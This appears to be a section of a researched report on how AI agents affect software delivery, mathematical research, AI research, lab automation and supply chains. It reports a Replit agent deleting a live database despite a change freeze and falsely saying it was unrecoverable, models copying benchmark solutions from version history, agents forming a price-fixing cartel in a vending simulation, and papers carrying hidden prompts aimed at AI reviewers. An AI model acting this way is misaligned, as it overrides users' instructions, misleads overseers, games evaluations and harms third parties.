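It is less clear whether agents make checking slower. At this company, AI pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than human ones, though those from four of the five drew more comments. The open-source result may reflect easier tasks, since the study didn't compare pull requests by the same author.

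### From lines of code to software in use

After a pull request is merged, further stages remain before there is a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured these later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table gives the percentage increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a recorded set of related changes, and a repository holds the code of one project.

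| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working beside a developer | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits. It adds estimates for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to estimates for people who adopted agents years later, so no single group of developers showed that increase. The 20% increase in releases varied by agent. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code's adopters, but the estimates for the two other agents were close to zero. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled to begin with.

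Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor *g* and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

(0.75·g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

In the formula, 0.75 is the weight on the previous stage's output. The exponents follow from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for missing human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Applying it five times predicts 1.09 times as many releases, and the measured figure was 1.10.

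The model fits the data well, but its two parameters come from the same data, and Demirer and colleagues call it highly stylised. The model also implies a ceiling similar to the 1/(1 − *s*) limit on speeding up part of a process. Even an infinite supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59% and releases by about 9%. Agents working beside a developer have already exceeded both limits, which suggests that they help directly with later stages as well as writing code faster. If agents take over more of those stages, the gap between code and releases should narrow.

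The extra releases have not yet found many users. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and releases on Google's Android store recovered modestly from a long decline. Yet total use of each month's new apps over their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores. On iPhones, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could have larger benefits.

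The two studies disagree about why gains grow over time. He and colleagues associate the growth with accumulated use, but they could not separate it from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch and saw their output rise sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Early adopters of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise. This favours the explanation that models improved, but autocomplete also takes much less learning than managing agents does.

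### METR's trials

Both studies observed developers who chose whether to use AI. In early 2025, METR instead ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the developers believed it had made them faster. The trial is now mostly outdated as a measure of AI's effect, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

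METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many cases where AI helps most. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very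 weak evidence of how much larger.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but again rely on self-assessment. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. In March 2025, the original trial was measuring a slowdown. Different people answered a different question, so the results don't strictly conflict, but METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

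### Quality, security and failures in use

A change can pass every test and still cause extra work months later. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, compared code from five agents with human code in open-source projects and found that, over time, developers rewrote or removed the agents' code more often than human code. The agents' code may have been worse, or people may use agents for parts of a program that change a lot anyway. Other research, cited by He and colleagues, is mixed. Some studies found that AI code added complexity and future maintenance work, but in a controlled experiment, later developers found AI-assisted code no harder to maintain.

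There is also some evidence of problems at release. According to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Google's DORA research programme linked AI adoption to faster delivery but less stable software. Many firms can tolerate this trade-off because they can easily undo a bad release, sometimes in minutes.

Revert rates are a poor measure of security, because a vulnerability can remain in working code for years before anyone notices. Before the Bun port was merged, an AI reviewer found code that would have freed the same memory twice, an error that attackers can sometimes exploit. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fed Bun's parsers automatically generated input 100 billion times, which led to around 15 more fixes. Few teams would check agent-written code this thoroughly. About 4% of the Rust code is still in sections marked "unsafe",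 where the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory.

The worst failures may bypass the process for changing code. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent told him that the data were unrecoverable, but he was able to restore them. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. Tests and code review would not have helped, because the agent acted directly on the live data instead of proposing a change. Changes to code under version control are easy to reverse, but an agent with access to a running system can do damage that is much harder to undo.

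### Why two leading benchmarks lost their value

For years, AI developers reported progress in coding using scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its solution works. Because the projects are public, the original fixes can end up in a model's training data.

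OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 84%, so a higher score could reflect luck or memory of the original fix as easily as better programming.

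OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and some task descriptions are too vague or misleading for an agent to know what the tests require. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. A score earned by copying doesn't show how well a model would fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

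## Scientific research

AI models now do some of the work at every stage of research, from posing a question and proposing an answer to testing it, checking the result and publishing. How a field checks results limits how much an agent can do alone, and fields differ greatly in this respect. Software can check a formal mathematical proof. Anyone with the code and data can rerun a computational study, although getting the same numbers again doesn't show that it was the right study to run. Confirming a laboratory finding takes materials, equipment and time, however quickly a model suggested it.

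If cheap checking matters as much as the delegation formula implies, agents should have got furthest in mathematics, and so far they have.

### Proofs that software can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and formulas and leave out steps that an expert can fill in. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can have no gaps, because a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Many of those results are in a shared library called Mathlib.

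A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly valid, but only for the statement as written in Lean. For example, the equation x³ + y³ = z³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. If the Lean version didn't exclude zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a solution, and Lean would accept this "disproof" of a true theorem. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms.

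Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark built on this kind of checking. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public list of them. For the benchmark, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026. The agent had to decide whether each conjecture was true, find an argument and write it in Lean. It had mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no internet access. Each attempt ended when the agent solved the problem, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

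A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. Each took about 15 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems using over $220,000 of compute, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful runs together cost less than $5,500, so nearly all the money went on failed runs. That is affordable only because Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, so no mathematician has to spend a week finding the mistake in each one.

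Retrying helped less than one might expect, because at these budgets Astra's success depended much more on the problem than on luck. It solved two of the problems on every attempt (six of six and four of four). It made between two and five attempts on most of the problems it never solved, 172 in total.

The scores probably understate the model's mathematical ability, because an agent may find a proof and then fail to write it in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in an 18-page argument. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not yet contain.

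The results also became outdated quickly. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model wrote most of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

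Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that a result costs between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. If each group corresponds to one of the problems posed, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. The three-hour average covers only published results. If the failed attempts took as long, each published result required more than 30 hours.

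About 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The remaining 58% depend on human readers to check them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were published without full verification.

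Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. It said that its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

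Experts could not have read all 722 results in a day, so the fact that only three were withdrawn does not show that the error rate is low. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

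Two of the best-known results show how much the evidence varies within the release. One is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. The other result concerns whether any algorithm could decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either could invalidate the proof, just as one sign error led to the removal of three manuscripts.

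Reviewers have also struggled to read some of the papers. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a Monash University mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The quality is uneven, though. Infobae quotes a New York University mathematician who dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and another, in Chile, who thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

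It isn't clear how much of the research OpenAI's staff directed. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, responded that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Only ten of the results came with prompts and summaries of the model's attempts. Some of the questions were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion that several mathematicians suspected the model had chosen them. If they are right, the model has also begun to do the first stage of research, but OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this.

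### Valid proofs that nobody fully understands

A month before the manuscripts, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result is true may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

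OpenAI handled its next major result, on Yang–Mills theory, differently, asking five physicists to assess the proof before releasing it. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the open question was whether it has a sound mathematical basis. The five reviewers confirmed that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

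The most famous result came ten days later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the important zeros of the zeta function on a single line. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within a day. They removed anything executable from a copy of the files, in case it contained malicious code, and then ran several independent checkers on that copy.

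This proof was certified in a day, whereas checking a typical proof takes half a year or more. The project was not autonomous, however. Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he directed the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

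A result that is hard to follow is a bigger problem in mathematics than it would be in accounting. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and hoped that a proof would bring new methods. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it has. Lean can confirm that a theorem holds, but people still have to work out what else the argument can be used for.

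The article also considers whether the ability behind such proofs extends far beyond mathematics and code. There is some evidence that AI ability is uneven even between those two. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics, with a record 170 on Epoch's scale, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### Research on AI itself

Agents should also be well suited to AI research, since most experiments consist of code, data and computing time. Rerunning the code will reveal some mistakes, but not whether the comparison was fair or whether the experiment tested what the paper's title describes.

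In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all tasks in that range without help. "Intern" seems a fair description, though the claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements.

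Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post, Anthropic (2026) put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If they exaggerate Claude's role by the same proportion every month, the level is too high but the growth is real. If newer models give higher ratings than older ones would for the same work, part of the growth is also false. The index is still more relevant here than the share of code that Claude writes, because an agent can write all the code for an experiment that a person designed.

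*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes an outside test of agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

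Two studies are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, the agents could build and run experiments but did not produce research that specialists would accept, and a count of completed engineering tasks would not have shown this.

### How an automated laboratory works

In an automated laboratory, a model designs experiments and robots carry them out. If the goal is to make a protein more cheaply, the model starts each cycle with that goal, a list of available ingredients and the results so far. It proposes a batch of recipes, one for each small well in a plastic plate. Software rejects any recipe that the machines can't make, such as one that would overfill a well. Robots then dispense the liquids, keep the plates at the right temperature and measure how much protein each well contains. The model uses these measurements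 to design the next batch.

An agent follows this same loop when it repairs a program, but here each turn takes hours or days and uses up materials. A batch of thousands of recipes makes up for some of the delay, though it can't speed up the reaction itself.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of inside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and reduced the cost of producing a test protein by about 40% compared with the previous best result. People chose the goal, prepared the reagents and loaded the machines.

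The task suited a model unusually well because cost per gram is a single number, an instrument can measure the yield, and a useless mixture wastes only a tiny amount of liquid. Drug safety research has no equally quick measure of success. Even in protein production, a recipe that works for one protein may fail for another.

### Who made the discovery

Even a successful experiment can't show who had the idea for it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the dispute in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

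The group's objection is about where the hypothesis came from, so it would stand even if the enzymes worked exactly as described. Settling it would require records showing what the group told Claude and whether that information could have reached the model Anthropic used. Without such records, the case is poor evidence that a model can form an original hypothesis in biology, though it may still be reasonable evidence that Claude can help develop one.

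Mathematics has had the same problem, and Lean does not help with it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were also working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in a nearly 250-page OpenAI paper used ideas from recent publications without proper citation. In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had in fact found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about.

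That model was useful as a search tool, but describing its results as new was a mistake. As models process more of the literature and more conversations with researchers, it will become harder to tell whether their ideas are new or came from a paper or a researcher.

### Cheap papers and scarce reviewers

Before a journal publishes a paper, other experts normally review it, usually without pay. If an AI model can produce a paper in an afternoon, these reviewers may not keep up. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took two working days to judge, one expert would need more than six years to judge them all.

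Real reviews can take much longer. First Proof, a project that tests AI models on research-level mathematics, paid experts to grade the models' answers and brought them together for two days of intensive review. One member of the team described the work to Scientific American as "kind of a painful, thankless task". OpenAI, which had entered an earlier round, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

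There is more concern about papers produced with little effort than data on how many exist. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers that authors post online before review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The rise may partly reflect authors' greater willingness to disclose AI use, and it doesn't prove that there are more papers. It does mean that reviewers increasingly have to judge work done partly with AI.

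Lean could relieve some of the pressure on reviewers in mathematics. If journals required a formal proof from authors who rely heavily on AI, reviewers could concentrate on whether the statement is right, the result is new and the explanation is readable. Judging by the million-line proofs, this would probably be a heavy burden for authors without a large computing budget. Biology and AI research have no equivalent to formal proof, and a polished paper about a bad experiment can look much like a paper about a good one. Overload is therefore a more serious threat in those fields, even though the largest single release of papers came in mathematics.

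One problem with using AI to review papers is that authors can write text to influence it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes published papers that contain prompts aimed at AI reviewers.

Faster results have also changed when researchers publish. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result because of a rumoured AI proof of a major problem in their field. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun to use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim priority for a theorem and leave the explanation for later, perhaps for somebody else to write.

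Many mathematicians object to how AI companies have approached mathematics. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement that AI companies harm the field by treating its problems as benchmarks. Others were delighted with the October release, which the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought marked the start of a new era. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the results.

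An independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has urged companies to disclose the models, prompts and computing power they use, and to publish through repositories they don't control. It also advised them not to choose which experts see a result first, because this creates unequal access and lets a company benefit from the experts' reputations. A day later, OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result with a committee it had chosen. It made similar arrangements for a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the computer scientists examining that result, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis, stressed that their participation didn't certify it. They are working without pay, and they have asked their colleagues how the field should reward people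 who check and explain what AI produces.

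## Supply chains for goods

Suppose a retailer wants garden chairs in its shops by April. In the autumn, someone has to forecast how many will sell, decide how many to order, and agree a price and delivery date with a factory. Later, someone books space on a ship, plans lorry routes from the port and files a customs declaration stating what the chairs are, what they are worth and where they come from. If the factory then says that only 600 of the 1,000 chairs will be ready on time, the retailer has to wait, pay another factory more or sell fewer chairs.

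Firms have used optimisation software to manage parts of their supply chains for decades. The software takes numbers, such as past sales, current stock and the capacity of each lorry, and calculates the cheapest order or route within rules that people have set. It can't use an email from a factory until someone converts its contents into numbers. A language-model agent can read the email, ask for an earlier delivery date, get a quote from another factory and place an order. It can also run the older software as a tool.

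A firm could reasonably advertise an "autonomous supply chain" if its ordering program places orders without anyone's approval, even if the program uses no language model. The word "agent" doesn't imply a language model either, because researchers were already modelling supply chains as networks of software agents in 1998. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites that early work and describes most uses of language models in supply chains so far as narrow, with a single model doing a single task such as forecasting demand. The claims relevant to Mako's prediction are about systems that negotiate and commit a company's money in response to messages.

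### Why orders swing more than sales

Orders tend to vary more than sales, and the variation grows at each stage from the shop back to the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) showed that it can occur even when every firm follows a sensible rule.

Under their rule, a seller sets a weekly target for its stock, counting goods already on order, and orders enough to reach it. The target is *L* times the average weekly sales over the last *p* weeks, where *L* is the delivery time in weeks plus one. Each order therefore equals last week's sales plus any change in the target. When a new week enters the average, an old one drops out, so

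order = (1 + L/p) × last week's sales − (L/p) × sales *p* weeks before that.

If sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

This is a minimum, because a real seller also keeps safety stock and adjusts it when sales become more or less erratic.

If *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, a shop that normally sells 100 chairs a week orders 114 after a week in which it sells 110. The extra four chairs are the two-chair rise in its weekly forecast multiplied by *L*. Orders then return to 100, but five weeks after the busy one they dip to 96 as that week drops out of the average. The variance ratio is 2.12. The shop's supplier sees only these orders and treats them as demand. If the next two firms up the chain use the same rule, the ratio reaches 2.12³, or about 9.5, so orders at the top typically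 swing about three times as widely as sales.

Sharing sales data has a limited benefit. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* gives a formula for a chain in which every firm forecasts from the shop's actual sales. The formula adds the values of *L* along the chain instead of multiplying the effects of the stages, and in this example the ratio falls from 9.5 to about 6.3. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five would cut the ratio to about 3.2 even without shared data, but the forecast would respond more slowly to a lasting change in demand. The formulas assume that a firm can return surplus stock free of charge, which few suppliers would accept.

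An agent might do better than this rule if it learned that a busy week was due to a heatwave. It might also do much worse, for example by ordering far too much when the shelves are empty.

### Language models in the beer game

The beer distribution game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s, tests how well people cope with these delays. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain, and they pay for both unsold stock and late orders. Shipments typically take two weeks. The players can't communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers buy 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

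Long and colleagues gave each role to a language-model agent and ran the 25-week game 30 times per model. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The students are a reasonable benchmark because earlier research found that experienced managers do about as well in this game. The table gives the total cost for the whole chain, with the spread between runs as a percentage of the average. The budget-cap figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Long and colleagues report.

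| Agents | Average cost | Costliest run | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without special help, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the student teams', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. With better prompts, shared data and spending limits, Qwen-3 4B's costs were 80% lower. These comparisons are approximate because the percentages imply different average costs for the students, about 5,900 from the 33% figure and about 6,900 from the 77% figure.

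The choice of model mattered most. Older models without step-by-step reasoning had roughly twice the students' costs, and two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Model size was a poor guide to performance, since Qwen-3 4B is very small.

Giving the agents more information had mixed effects. Telling every agent the current week's customer demand lowered costs for all the models, by 7% for Qwen-3 4B and 18% for GPT-5 mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility greatly helped GPT-4o mini, an older model, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock levels often made the bullwhip effect worse. People seem to react differently. In a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue, cited in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), sharing stock data reduced the swings among human players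 but didn't remove them. A dashboard designed for a firm's human buyers may therefore not suit an agent.

### The costly runs

GPT-5 mini's costs were on average a third lower than the student teams', but its most expensive run cost more than the average student team's. Customer demand was the same in every run, so the differences in cost between runs came from the agents' choices.

Long and colleagues separate this from ordinary bullwhip by splitting the variance of an order into two parts:

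Var(order) = Var(E[order | demand]) + E[Var(order | demand)].

The first term measures how the average order changes when demand changes, which is the effect in the Chen formula. The second measures how much orders differ between runs with identical demand. For a fixed formula, the second term is zero. To isolate this term for Qwen-3 4B, the researchers had customers buy exactly 4 units every week. The retailer's orders hardly varied between runs, but the variation grew towards the factory and as the game went on. Long and colleagues call this growth "agent bullwhip".

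Asking the model for 10 or 100 answers and using the most common one didn't help. Voting makes orders steadier only if the answers cluster around one number, and the researchers think the model has no stable ordering policy that would produce such a cluster. It overreacts to late orders and fails to account for stock already on its way.

Training was more effective. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than in parallel games. Average cost fell by 40%, and the cost of the most expensive run fell by more than half. All four roles shared one model, which learned from experience at every position in the chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role on only that role's experience, the agents did worse than with no training.

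Separate training failed, but the lack of pooled experience may have mattered more than the lack of a common goal, because the best version of the shared training also scored each agent on its own costs. In real supply chains, the four roles belong to four companies that keep their costs private. A software supplier could still provide pooled experience through simulation, without seeing any company's accounts, if the simulated chain were realistic enough.

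The budget cap is much simpler. It limited the agents' total spending to twice total customer demand and cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by about 22%, although an earlier part of the same paper gives only 3% for a budget limit on this model. The cap stops an agent from placing a huge order when it runs out of stock. However, the researchers knew total demand in advance, while a firm would have to forecast it. A cap based on a forecast could block a large order when sales rise sharply.

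Capable agents still amplify order swings, though probably less than students do, since the agents' costs are much lower. Many firms already use ordering software, which is a better comparison for them than students. Simchi-Levi describes the rule behind the Chen formula as one that firms often use, and the rule always produces the same order from the same data. An agent would have to beat that software on cost by enough to make up for the agent's occasional bad runs.

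### Agents that run small shops

The beer game reduces each decision to one number, but a shopkeeper also has to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month-long trial, conducted with the AI-testing company Andon Labs, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

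By December 2025, Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting. A person still had to approve its purchases because it had no access to a payment page, so the trial is better evidence about an agent's commercial judgement than about autonomous operation.

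Anthropic also had a second agent act as chief executive and supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the business often lost the money anyway. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic noticed that they shared many blind spots. A firm that plans to reduce human checking by having one agent review another's orders should at least use different models for the two.

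These businesses were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven vending machines with just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine. The machines also did worse with less friendly customers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that when Wall Street Journal journalists tested one with a starting balance of $1,000, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke.

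Andon Labs also runs simulations, which let researchers compare models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and that models rarely recovered. Breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

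Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to build up a vending business. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models keep working steadily all year and find good prices by bargaining persistently or switching suppliers. Weaker models can be too trusting. GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier before getting an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

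Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the same year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so Astra earned about a quarter of what a skilled person might. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. Both the human figure and the five-year projection are uncertain, since the first is an estimate and the second assumes that scores keep rising at the same rate.

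An agent with a high balance may also have acted in ways that would get a real company into trouble. Andon Labs runs a competitive version in which several agents sell from the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel in this version and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so a firm would have to check an agent's messages as well as its profits.

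### A real shop in San Francisco

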